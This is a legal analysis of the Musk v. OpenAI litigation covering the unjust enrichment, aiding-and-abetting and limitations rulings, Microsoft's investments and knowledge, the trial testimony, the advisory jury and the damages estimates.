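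She also compared the unjust enrichment claim only with the fraud claim, and did not answer OpenAI's objection that it overlapped with the charitable trust claim too. That overlap is greater, because both claims depend on Musk having donated on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology.

OpenAI also argued that Musk never expected to be paid. It cited *Taylor v. Google*, a 2024 federal appeals court decision, for the rule that a plaintiff seeking payment for a benefit he provided must show that both sides expected him to be compensated. A donor cannot meet that test, since a payment generally does not count as a charitable contribution if the giver expects a substantial benefit in return. OpenAI said that expecting a charity to follow conditions differs from expecting to be paid.

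The judge held that the rule applies to quantum meruit, a form of quasi-contract that lets someone recover the reasonable value of services. If a plumber fixes a pipe without agreeing a price, it matters whether both sides thought he was working for money or as a favour. Musk was not asking for wages, so his expectations about payment were irrelevant. She also noted that OpenAI seemed to abandon the argument in its reply brief, then raised it again at the hearing.

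Gonzalez Rogers was right that the rule fits services better than gifts of money. A person who gives money for a purpose that fails may have a good claim to get it back, even if he never expected a fee. OpenAI's closest authority was *Coleman v. Frontier Mission Fellowship*, an unpublished 2023 California appellate decision. The plaintiff said he donated his services on condition that a university permanently maintain its campus, and the court refused to let him use quasi-contract to enforce that condition. Gonzalez Rogers did not mention *Coleman*. She could have distinguished it because it involved services, but its reasoning about conditional donations would also apply to money.

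Her answer also created a problem for Musk, because if his theory "does not relate to the provision of Musk's services", it is hard to see how he could use it to recover the value of his recruiting, advice or reputation. That would leave only the money, which he had paid to the nonprofit through intermediaries. When the judge rejected the equivalent claim against Microsoft, she faulted Musk for not showing that the company had obtained a benefit "directly" from him. She did not ask whether Altman or Brockman had received anything directly from him, and OpenAI had not made that argument for them.

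She left one last objection, that the claim was too old, for the trial to resolve.

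## The claims against Microsoft

Microsoft had made Musk no promises and received none of his donations, but he alleged that it had knowingly financed OpenAI's breach of its duties to him. This claim, for aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty, was the only one of his three against Microsoft to survive the January order.

### What Microsoft paid and what it got

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI began while Musk was still co-chair. In August 2016 Altman told Musk he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" over three years, and Musk approved the switch from Amazon to Microsoft, according to court exhibits reviewed by GeekWire. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that the arrangement was commercial from the start and that Microsoft expected publicity in return for its discounts, Quartz (2026) reported.

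Between 2019 and 2024 Microsoft invested in OpenAI's for-profit arm four times. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* gives these terms:

| Date | Amount | Cap on Microsoft's return | Rights to OpenAI's technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | An exclusive licence to sell one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make it open source |
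| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Wider rights to sell the resulting technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20 percent a year from January 2025 | Wider rights again |
| Late 2024 | $750 million | No figure given | None described |

Microsoft also agreed in 2019 to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models, and became the only cloud provider for both the nonprofit and the for-profit company. According to an internal OpenAI memo, the deal let Microsoft approve or block "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure. These decisions needed approval from a majority of the investing partners, weighted by how much each had invested, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the money.

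The first three caps add up to $92 billion, about seven times what Microsoft invested. GeekWire reported from the trial that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the board the same $92 billion figure as a projected return in January 2023. In July 2019, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, was not convinced that OpenAI's cap on profits was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", since it was larger than 90 percent of public companies. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the caps on Microsoft's return.

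### What aiding and abetting requires

A person who helps someone else break a duty can be liable for the breach even if he doesn't owe the duty himself. Under *Casey v. U.S. Bank*, a 2005 California appeals court decision, Musk had to prove that Microsoft knew OpenAI's conduct was a breach of duty and gave it "substantial assistance or encouragement". Microsoft must have actually known of "the specific primary wrong" it helped with. It is not enough to have suspected that "something fishy was going on", as a federal judge put it in *AngioScore v. TriReme Medical* (2014).

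Defendants rarely admit to actual knowledge, so a plaintiff may prove it with circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a jury can infer it. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that Musk could succeed by showing that Microsoft "must have known". This is a stricter test than whether Microsoft should have known, because a company that was merely careless about asking questions did not have actual knowledge.

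Microsoft also argued that it had not intended to help with a breach. The judge answered that the law does not separately require intent. A defendant who knows about the breach only has to intend the actions that assist it. Microsoft's motion did not dispute that its help was substantial, so the claim depended on what Microsoft knew.

### The evidence of knowledge

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left OpenAI's board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email on 7 March whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about the plans. He wrote that he could not imagine, "ideologically", that they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

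The email shows that a senior executive saw a possible conflict with donors 16 months before Microsoft invested. In applying the law, the judge quoted only the sentence about what Scott could not imagine. In the sentence before it, he wonders what the donors know, which suggests that he had no information about their arrangements with OpenAI. The word "ideologically" also points to the donors' beliefs rather than the terms of their gifts.

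At the trial, Scott said he had been asking whether OpenAI was in a position to pursue the plans at all, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, GeekWire reported. Later in 2018, Altman told him over dinner that Hoffman was investing in the for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board. That would have settled any worry about Hoffman, but Scott had written "donors", in the plural, and he learned nothing from this news about the others.

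Scott also testified that when he wrote the email he did not know whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. This is harder to believe, because the email contrasts an "open" effort with a "closed" one. Musk's lawyer also showed him an earlier message in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet".

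The judge's second piece of evidence was a set of notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020. They record a wish not "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" what the judge took to be OpenAI. Nadella said Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Musk had complained publicly the month before that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, so the executives may have been worried about bad publicity. Unlike Scott's email, the notes show that the executives knew Musk objected, but his objection doesn't mean he had a legal right to stop what he objected to.

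In February 2022 Altman shared a plan to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Under American tax law, a charity that goes too far in serving private interests can lose its tax exemption. The plan is the only one of the three documents that mentions a legal problem. But the problem concerned tax law, not promises to donors, and Microsoft could have read the plan as an attempt to comply. The nonprofit also still had formal control after the $10 billion investment, since its board was able to fire Altman in November 2023.

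Gonzalez Rogers added that Microsoft executives knew about OpenAI's nonprofit mission and Musk's role as a major donor. She did not list the 2019 licence among her evidence of knowledge, although it was useful to Musk. The licence kept one of OpenAI's models closed for a year, so Microsoft knew that OpenAI was departing from openness in that case. But it does not show that Microsoft knew OpenAI had promised Musk it would be open.

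In its defence, Microsoft pointed out that no witness had testified that anyone told the company about duties to Musk. In the agreements of 2019, 2021 and 2023, OpenAI had also given warranties, or contractual assurances, that it was not breaching any obligation to a third party. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with Musk.

The lack of testimony was the most serious gap in Musk's case. The warranties are weaker evidence, because a large investor would want them even if it suspected nothing. The tax application is weaker still, because it predates the ultimatum and assurances of September 2017. Gonzalez Rogers held that all this "only contradicts" Musk's account and does not negate the emails and notes. That was correct, because she could not choose between conflicting evidence at summary judgment.

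### Knowledge of a duty or of a change in direction

The documents show that Microsoft knew OpenAI was turning from open research into a closed business, and that at least one executive thought donors might mind. But Musk's claim required more, because an outsider can see that a donor will feel betrayed without knowing of any legal duty to him. Musk's gifts created a trust only if he had attached terms to them, and every document on the judge's list would look the same if he had attached none.

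Gonzalez Rogers made this gap look smaller by describing the duty broadly. She found a genuine dispute about whether Microsoft knew its investment contributed to a breach of duties "to OpenAI's donors, including Musk". But Musk was not suing over a duty OpenAI owed to all its donors.

Her ruling on the trust claim supported a better answer, which she did not use. She had held that a donor's terms could match the charity's mission. If Musk's terms were that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology, then anyone who knew the mission knew the terms. Microsoft's slides from August 2016 described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But Microsoft would also have had to know that Musk had made his gifts conditional on that mission, and no document shows that it did. A jury could have inferred this from Scott's email, but the inference is weak.

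The judge also did not assess each investment separately, although the claim required Microsoft to have known about the breach when it helped. For the $1 billion investment in 2019, Musk had little evidence of that knowledge beyond Scott's email and Microsoft's familiarity with the mission. The notes and the restructuring plan could support his claim only for later investments.

Musk's testimony made the early evidence less useful. He said that he had not seen the 2019 and 2021 deals as a problem and that OpenAI "stole the charity" with the 2023 deal, Local News Matters reported. This helped him argue that he had sued in time, but it is hard to argue that Microsoft knew of a breach in the first two deals if Musk, the donor, saw none.

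The ruling is defensible because the judge had to draw every reasonable inference in Musk's favour, but she was generous to call his evidence of Microsoft's knowledge "considerable".

### The two claims that fell

Musk's tortious interference claim failed because he had given up the implied contract it depended on, a point Microsoft made in a footnote. The quasi-contract he relied on instead could not support the claim because it is not an agreement that an outsider can persuade someone to break. His separate unjust enrichment claim failed because Microsoft had profited from its own investments, not from any benefit Musk gave it directly.

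Musk could still try to recover Microsoft's profits for aiding and abetting. California courts can order a defendant who knowingly helped with a breach of fiduciary duty to give up its gains, a remedy called disgorgement. The main authority is *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners*, a 2014 appeal decision about investors who bought shares in a company whose founders had broken their duties to the plaintiff. The court held that the investors could be made to give up their profit on the shares. Under that approach, Musk did not need to show that Microsoft's gains had come directly from him.

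Microsoft tried to limit this remedy before the trial by asking the judge to exclude the calculations of Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, because he had not separated the gains due to Microsoft's misconduct from those due to OpenAI's. Gonzalez Rogers refused in a March 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She reasoned that someone who aids and abets a wrong is liable for the wrong itself, so Wazzan did not have to divide the gains. Jurors would decide "which investments, if any" had caused the harm.

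Musk's donations totaled $38 million, but he sought as much as $25 billion from Microsoft, according to Local News Matters. Microsoft had argued that he could not claim its profits through unjust enrichment if ordinary damages would compensate him adequately. The judge did not decide that point in January because she was ending the separate claim anyway.

### Microsoft's defence at trial

By the time of the trial, the claim against Microsoft was for aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen told jurors in his opening statement that the company had been "a responsible partner every step of the way", according to ARY News' *Elon Musk wanted 'keys to kingdom,' OpenAI lawyer says at trial*. Cohen also said that Musk had changed his position on OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

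Microsoft then kept a low profile. Cohen later said in Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that Microsoft had nothing to do with OpenAI's founding or Musk's departure. When those subjects came up, his team asked witnesses only whether Microsoft had been involved and whether they had told the company anything.

Nadella testified on 11 May. Microsoft's lawyer Jay Jurata asked him in turn whether Musk had contacted him to object to the 2019 investment, the 2020 exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model and the 2023 investment. Nadella said no each time, and added that he and Musk had each other's phone numbers. The testimony was effective, but it proved only that Musk had not complained to Nadella directly. The October 2020 notes show that Nadella knew by then that Musk disliked what he saw as a closed OpenAI.

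Nadella also stressed how much Microsoft had risked. He called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford a second supercomputer for its own researchers and had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo confronted him with the $92 billion projection, Nadella replied that the return could just as easily have been zero. The risk was a good reason for Microsoft to keep its profits, but it was irrelevant to whether the company knew of a breach.

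On cross-examination, Nadella conceded that he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. His testimony helped Musk argue that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, but it was weaker evidence that Microsoft had known of any terms attached to Musk's donations.

Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, gave the most direct evidence about those terms. He testified that Microsoft had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk" in its checks before investing. But Musk had no written gift agreement, so a search of OpenAI's papers might have found nothing even if he had set conditions in conversation. Scott could not say whether Microsoft's lawyers had checked that the deal complied with nonprofit law.

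Musk's lawyers also tried to show that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Molo quoted Nadella's podcast remark that "we are below them, above them and around them". Nadella said he had been talking about the technology, and about reassuring people that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI collapsed, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98 percent of the for-profit company's capital and could effectively block major transactions, but said it had never rejected a request.

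Microsoft answered that it was not yet involved when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. It invested four months after OpenAI announced the subsidiary, but Altman had told it about his commercial plans a year before the announcement. The argument also did little to answer Musk's complaint about the 2023 deal, to which Microsoft was a party. If that deal was a breach, Microsoft's $10 billion investment was plainly substantial help.

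In his closing argument, Cohen said the quarrel between Musk and Altman essentially did not concern Microsoft, Bloomberg reported. Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that the jurors skipped the questions about aiding and abetting. They therefore never decided whether Microsoft had known of a breach. The court dismissed the claim against Microsoft along with the others, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

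## Whether Musk sued in time

Musk could lose for suing too late even if he was right about the trust, the assurances and Microsoft. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. Four months earlier, Gonzalez Rogers had thought the timing too uncertain to decide without a trial.

### The deadlines and when they start

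A statute of limitations is the legal deadline for filing a claim, and in California its length depends on the kind of claim. The deadline is three years for fraud. It was two years for Musk's quasi-contract claim of unjust enrichment, because state law sets that limit for obligations that don't rest on a written document. At the trial, the judge told jurors to allow three years for both breach of charitable trust and aiding and abetting it, Local News Matters reported.

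Musk sued the OpenAI defendants on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft on 14 November 2024. Counting back from those dates gives the cutoffs:

| Claim | Defendant | Period | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI defendants | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Fraud and constructive fraud (dropped before trial) | OpenAI defendants | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI defendants | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
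| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

Some press accounts get these dates wrong. Local News Matters once misprints Microsoft's year as 2022. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026) gives August 2021 for every claim against the OpenAI defendants, which overlooks the shorter period for unjust enrichment. If the judge had counted from Musk's earlier suit in state court, filed in February 2024, it would have made little difference, because the cutoffs would have moved back by only about five months.

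The time limit for suing normally starts to run when the last thing needed for a claim has happened. Under the discovery rule, it starts later, when the plaintiff "discovers, or has reason to discover" the claim. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers took both rules from *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions*, a 2013 decision of the California Supreme Court. Musk could therefore sue over something OpenAI did in 2019, before the cutoff, if he neither knew nor should have known of the wrong until after the cutoff.

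A plaintiff can have "reason to discover" a claim long before he has proof of it. OpenAI quoted *Vera v. REL-BC*, a 2021 California appeals court decision, for the rule that the limitations period starts once the plaintiff learns "facts that should raise suspicion and trigger a further investigation". Lawyers call this inquiry notice. The period then runs even if he leaves a worrying document unread or otherwise fails to investigate.

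### What Musk was told, and when

Most of the signs that OpenAI was building a business appeared before any of the cutoffs:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk suspects his co-founders of swindling him; Altman and Brockman reassure him |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP; Musk does not reply |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI LP; Musk does not reply |
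| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment |
| 14 September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment |
| 24 September 2020 | Musk tweets that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion |
| 5 August 2021 | Cutoff for charitable trust and fraud |
| 14 November 2021 | Cutoff for the claim against Microsoft |
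| 5 August 2022 | Cutoff for unjust enrichment |
| Late 2022 | Musk learns the terms of a proposed $10 billion deal with Microsoft |
| January 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft agree the $10 billion deal |

All three cutoffs fall between March 2021 and late 2022, a period when Musk is not known to have learned anything important, so the differences between the deadlines mattered little in practice. For every claim, the parties disputed whether he already had reason to suspect a breach by about the spring of 2021.

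The four-page term sheet stated that OpenAI aimed to raise $10 billion, according to ABC 17 News. Musk testified, "I didn't read the fine print, just the headline." The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026) dates the document to 31 August 2017, but the January order and Piedmont Exedra both put it in 2018. The 2018 date makes it a sign that OpenAI had returned to the idea of a for-profit after telling Musk it wanted to stay a nonprofit, rather than part of the 2017 talks that ended with his ultimatum.

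Musk's answer was a weak legal excuse, whichever part of the document he read. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pointed out how short the document was and suggested that Musk had described reading it differently in earlier sworn testimony. Inquiry notice depends on what a reasonable person in Musk's position would have learned, and someone who had suspected his co-founders a year earlier had good reason to read four pages about their new company.

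The March 2019 email helped Musk more. Altman told him that OpenAI had created a capped-profit company and raised a first round of money, but added that the investors knew "they should never expect a profit". When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed him that line at the trial, Musk replied, "I assumed he meant what he said" (Lopatto, 2026). Altman's line reads more like a warning to investors about risk than a promise that nobody would profit, since a company in which nobody could profit would not need a cap. Still, a reader who trusted Altman could have found it reassuring.

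On the day in March 2019 when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, Musk asked Altman to be "explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". OpenAI argued that he was protecting his own interests and then waited years before alleging fraud. The message proves that he knew about the arm at the time, but not that he thought it broke his terms. ABC 17 News reported that he told jurors he was fine with a for-profit subsidiary as long as it did not "overtake" the nonprofit.

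Whether the for-profit had overtaken the nonprofit depended on the size of its profit cap and how much the nonprofit had transferred to it. OpenAI had set the overall cap on investors' profits "north of $250 billion", with returns beyond that going to the nonprofit. It had also moved the nonprofit's staff and technology into OpenAI LP. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the size of the cap or the extent of the transfer. She noted that people close to Musk had received information about OpenAI's plans, but did not discuss whether their knowledge should count as his.

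### Why the judge found a real dispute

OpenAI proposed two starting dates for the three-year limit on the fraud claims, September 2017 and, at the latest, 2019. The earlier date relied on Musk's testimony that he had begun to suspect a swindle. Under that date, he would have had to sue Altman and Brockman by September 2020, the month of his last rent payment, while he was still supporting their charity.

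Gonzalez Rogers rejected the 2017 date by citing her earlier ruling that Musk might have relied on the assurances despite his suspicions. That ruling does not fully settle the timing question, because a person can suspect a lie and still rely on it, while under *Vera* a well-founded suspicion is enough to start the limitations period. She did not mention *Vera* and instead quoted a federal appeal decision, *Hamilton Materials v. Dow Chemical* (2007), under which the period starts only when a plaintiff learns, or is at least "put on notice", that a statement is false. OpenAI had cited the same case for notice of a "potential misrepresentation", which is a little easier for a defendant to prove.

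Her ruling on reliance contained a better answer, which was that Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk after he raised his doubts. Asking the people he suspected was a limited form of investigation. A jury could decide that their answers would have satisfied a reasonable person in 2017, when OpenAI had not yet created any for-profit company.

To argue that Musk had enough warning by 2019, OpenAI relied on the term sheet, the draft announcement, the public news of Microsoft's investment and Musk's own suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla. The suggestion is weak evidence because, although it shows that Musk was open to a for-profit, it could not have given him reason to suspect that anyone was deceiving him.

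Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually, "by a matter of degrees", and that he could not have discovered the full extent of the fraud until 2023. He called OpenAI's public disclosures "bare bones" and its profit cap "illusory", and pointed to the transfer of staff and technology. The judge concluded that these "competing narratives" left a genuine dispute about when he discovered the fraud or should have. She quoted *SEC v. Seaboard*, a 1982 federal appeals decision, on the "extremely difficult burden" facing a party that seeks to win without a trial by arguing that the other side had notice of fraud.

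That conclusion was sound, though she explained it only briefly. The undisclosed facts mattered because transferring staff and technology was a much bigger step than setting up a subsidiary. But the discovery rule also required her to consider whether the facts Musk had should have led him to ask about the rest. He had co-founded OpenAI, he had doubted his co-founders before, and Altman was emailing him directly. He could have asked how high the cap was. Trials usually settle questions like whether a reasonable donor would have asked, and she could have said so.

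On unjust enrichment, OpenAI argued that the limitations period began no later than Musk's last payment, on 14 September 2020. A two-year period would have ended in September 2022, and a three-year period in September 2023, eleven months before he sued. The judge applied the discovery rule here too. Musk said he had no reason to know of this claim until OpenAI publicly announced the $10 billion deal in 2023, and she wrote that if he was right, "the claim survives".

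The judge could also have answered the argument about the last payment by pointing to the basis of this claim, which she described as OpenAI's failure to follow the terms of an implied agreement. A donor cannot sue over a broken condition until someone breaks it, and that may happen long after he stops giving. The date of the last payment makes more sense as the starting point for the time limit when the payment itself was the wrong, as when a company overcharges a customer.

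### No ruling on the charitable trust deadline

The January order does not address whether Musk brought his charitable trust claim in time. In its 25-page motion, OpenAI argued that his fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment claims were too late, but it did not argue this about the trust claim, and the order records no argument about deadlines from Microsoft. Both defendants could still raise a timing defence at trial. The jury found three claims late, including two whose timing the judge had not considered in January.

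OpenAI's motion does not explain the omission. One plausible reason is that the argument was harder to win without a trial. The limitations period for a breach of trust claim cannot start before the breach, and Musk could point to the January 2023 deal, which was well within three years of his suit. For the fraud claims, OpenAI could argue that the period started with statements made in 2017.

The judge would probably also have left for trial the question of whether the trust claim was filed in time, if OpenAI had raised it. The trust claim had the same three-year limit as the fraud claim, and the evidence about what Musk knew was largely the same.

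### How Musk explained the delay at trial

Musk told jurors that his faith in OpenAI went through three phases. He was at first "enthusiastically supportive", then "a little uncertain", and finally convinced that "they were looting the nonprofit" (Michigan Public, 2026). PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* dates the third phase to late 2022, when he thought, "wait a second, these guys are betraying their promise."

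If Musk discovered the broken promise in late 2022, all his claims were in time, though unjust enrichment was in time by only a few months. FindLaw says he claimed to have discovered it in 2022, which would have been in time for both claims against OpenAI, but that is right only if he discovered it after 5 August. The middle phase was riskier for him, because a donor who is "a little uncertain" whether a charity is keeping to its mission may already have reason to investigate.

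A message from 2022 supports Musk's account. He told Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation felt like a "bait and switch", and Altman answered, "I agree it feels bad," according to ABC 17 News. This is good evidence that the new deal surprised Musk and that Altman did not treat the complaint as an old one. But Musk had made a similar complaint in public two years earlier.

Musk's argument had also changed since January. Before the trial he had said that OpenAI transformed itself gradually and that he found out late, but at the trial Molo argued that the breach itself came late, telling jurors that the 2023 deal was a "horse of a different color" from the 2019 and 2021 deals, Local News Matters reported. If OpenAI first broke the trust in 2023, Musk would not need the discovery rule, because the limitations period could not have started before then.

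Molo said Musk accepted the earlier deals because they capped Microsoft's return and involved sums he thought appropriate, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 12*. But the 2023 deal also capped Microsoft's return. Its cap was lower, at six times the money invested compared with twenty times in 2019, although it was due to rise each year from 2025. Molo's stronger points were that the 2023 deal was much bigger and gave Microsoft wider rights to OpenAI's technology.

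During cross-examination, Savitt reminded Musk of his earlier testimony that OpenAI had not broken its commitments as long as it capped investors' profits. Musk answered, "It depends on how high the cap is," and said that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point", as Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported. That position is reasonable, but OpenAI's overall cap of more than $250 billion dates from OpenAI LP in 2019. If that cap was too high, OpenAI broke the trust that year, and Musk again had to show that he had no reason to find out.

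Musk therefore had two possible answers to the deadline, but they conflicted. Stressing that OpenAI had changed gradually made it harder to present the 2023 deal as a separate wrong. He could say the early deals were acceptable, but then the facts OpenAI had kept from him in 2019 would help him less.

The distinction could have decided the case. CP24's *Musk, OpenAI lawyers begin closing arguments in landmark trial* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that Musk could not claim for harms before August 2021. Under that rule, a claim about the 2023 deal alone would have been in time. But Local News Matters described a stricter instruction, under which a claim was entirely barred if Musk knew or should have known before the cutoff that he could bring it. Under *Aryeh*, each in a series of separate breaches can start its own limitations period, so a suit may be late for the old breaches and in time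 for the new ones. This could help Musk only if jurors saw the 2023 deal as a new breach rather than the latest step in a change he already knew about.

### How the defendants argued that he was late

OpenAI and Microsoft were also in an awkward position, because they had to argue that Musk should have known from the events of 2018 to 2021 that he had a claim, while denying that they had done anything wrong. Local News Matters called this "an interesting dance". The two positions are consistent, because a defendant can say that a claim is false and that, even if it were true, the plaintiff sued too late. But a jury might still wonder how Musk could have noticed a breach that the defendants said never happened.

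Sarah Eddy, who represented OpenAI alongside Savitt, told Litigation Daily that the deadline defence largely overlapped with the defence on the merits. For both, OpenAI argued that Musk had known for years that the mission would take many billions of dollars, and had pushed for a for-profit that he would control. The overlap made the argument easier to follow, since jurors could use the same evidence to find either that Musk had set no condition against a large for-profit or that he had waited too long to enforce one. The argument works less well for facts that Altman had not shared, because someone can know that a charity needs billions without knowing that it has moved its staff and technology into a company.

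Microsoft based its timing defence on a single tweet. On 22 September 2020, OpenAI announced that it had exclusively licensed its GPT-3 language model to Microsoft. One Twitter user tagged Musk and asked what had happened to democratising the technology, and another suggested renaming the company "ClosedAI". Two days later, Musk tweeted that "this does seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

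Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen began his cross-examination by having Musk confirm he had called himself "literal" and someone who "said what he meant". Cohen then showed Musk the thread. Musk said that he had meant the tweet at the time, but that Altman later reassured him that OpenAI was still on mission and free to release its technology. Cohen established that the tweet came before Microsoft's cutoff and stopped there. He told the jury to "just remember the tweet" at the end of his closing argument.

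The tweet proves less than Cohen suggested. To sue Microsoft for aiding and abetting, Musk needed reason to think that OpenAI had broken a duty to him and that Microsoft had knowingly helped. He could believe that Microsoft had too much influence without suspecting either. His answer about Altman's reassurance might also have helped him, as the 2017 reassurances did in the January ruling. But by September 2020 he had seen OpenAI create a for-profit company, take $1 billion from Microsoft and license a model to it exclusively. Another assurance from Altman was therefore a weaker reason to stop asking questions than it had been in 2017.

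The tweet also affects Musk's two alleged conditions differently, though the January order did not distinguish between them when it discussed timing. On the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, he could say that the nonprofit was still in charge in 2020 and that he did not know how much it had given away. He has much less to say on the condition that OpenAI be open source. OpenAI removed the words "open source" from its certificate in April 2020, and in the tweet that September, more than ten months before the first cutoff, Musk called the exclusive licence "the opposite of open".

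## What the jury was asked and what the judge kept for herself

In January Gonzalez Rogers left the question of timing and most of the other disputed facts to a jury. Bloomberg Law reported after that month's hearing that, in her view, a jury must decide whether Altman had made Musk a promise, and a week later that she had ordered a jury trial. Both reports were correct, but a reader would have expected the jury's verdict to settle the case.

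By the time the trial opened on 27 April, the jury had only an advisory role. Jurors would say whether they thought the defendants were liable, and the judge would then decide for herself. Musk had also dropped two of his five remaining claims and stopped asking for money for himself.

### Law, equity and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury only in "suits at common law". The phrase dates from when England had separate courts of law and equity. Courts of law used juries and mostly awarded money to compensate for losses. The Court of Chancery, which handled equity, sat without a jury. It enforced trusts, ordered people to do things or to stop, and made wrongdoers hand over their gains. Federal courts now hear both kinds of case, but a judge must still decide which kind a claim is, mainly from the remedy the plaintiff wants.

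Fraud is a claim at law when the plaintiff wants compensation for what he lost, while breach of trust is a claim in equity. Unjust enrichment can be either, because a plaintiff may want back the money he handed over or the profits the defendant made with it.

Until April, Musk sought the defendants' profits on every claim. He argued that this was a legal remedy because the money would "pay for some benefit the defendant had received from him", words that OpenAI (2026) quoted in a filing of 10 April. The argument was doubtful because another judge of the same federal court had decided in an earlier copyright case, *Rearden LLC et al v. The Walt Disney Company et al*, that making a defendant give up its profits is an equitable remedy and carries no right to a jury.

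The judge in that case still gave the plaintiff an advisory jury, under Rule 39(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. When neither side has a right to a jury, the rule lets a judge seat an advisory one on her own initiative. If both sides consent, she can instead treat the verdict as binding. With an advisory jury, she must make her own findings of fact and conclusions of law.

Advisory juries are rare, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, told the outlet that their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, though a jury can help people accept the outcome as legitimate.

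Gonzalez Rogers came to this arrangement in stages. At a hearing on 13 March, she said that the jury's figure for damages would probably be advisory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026). Three days later, in Pretrial Order No. 1 of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she confirmed an undivided trial before nine jurors, with no alternates. She did not make the verdict on liability advisory until April, after Musk rewrote his list of remedies.

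### The $134 billion estimate

Musk's only damages expert, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that OpenAI and Microsoft had made between $79 billion and $134 billion in wrongful gains. Microsoft's share was at most about $25 billion, which leaves up to about $109 billion for OpenAI.

For OpenAI, Wazzan multiplied the value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the 50 to 75 percent of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. If the company were worth $500 billion and the nonprofit owned 26 percent of it, the nonprofit's stake would be worth $130 billion, and Musk's portion would be between $65 billion and $97.5 billion. For Microsoft, Wazzan estimated how much of its gain from investing in OpenAI could be traced to Musk's contributions.

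Most of the argument was about the 50 to 75 percent. According to Pretrial Order No. 2 of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Wazzan based it on:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018
- the stake proposed for Musk in a table of possible owners that the founders drew up in 2017
- Musk's current stake in xAI
- what Musk contributed besides money

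The first factor is relevant, but it leaves out everything other donors gave after Musk had left and was paying only rent. From 2016 to 2020 he provided less than a third of OpenAI's donations. The 2017 table described a for-profit company that the founders never agreed to create, and it fits badly with Musk's claim that he gave on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. His stake in xAI shows what a founder can keep in a company he controls, so it is weak evidence about a charity he left.

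Wazzan reasoned that Musk had provided seed money and deserved a share of what grew from it. But a donor, unlike a seed investor, doesn't bargain for shares or get any. In a January filing quoted by Bloomberg Law, lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft called the method "made up" and said that Musk wanted as much as 2,900 times what he had put in. That multiple fits only OpenAI's $109 billion, since the full $134 billion is about 3,500 times his $38 million.

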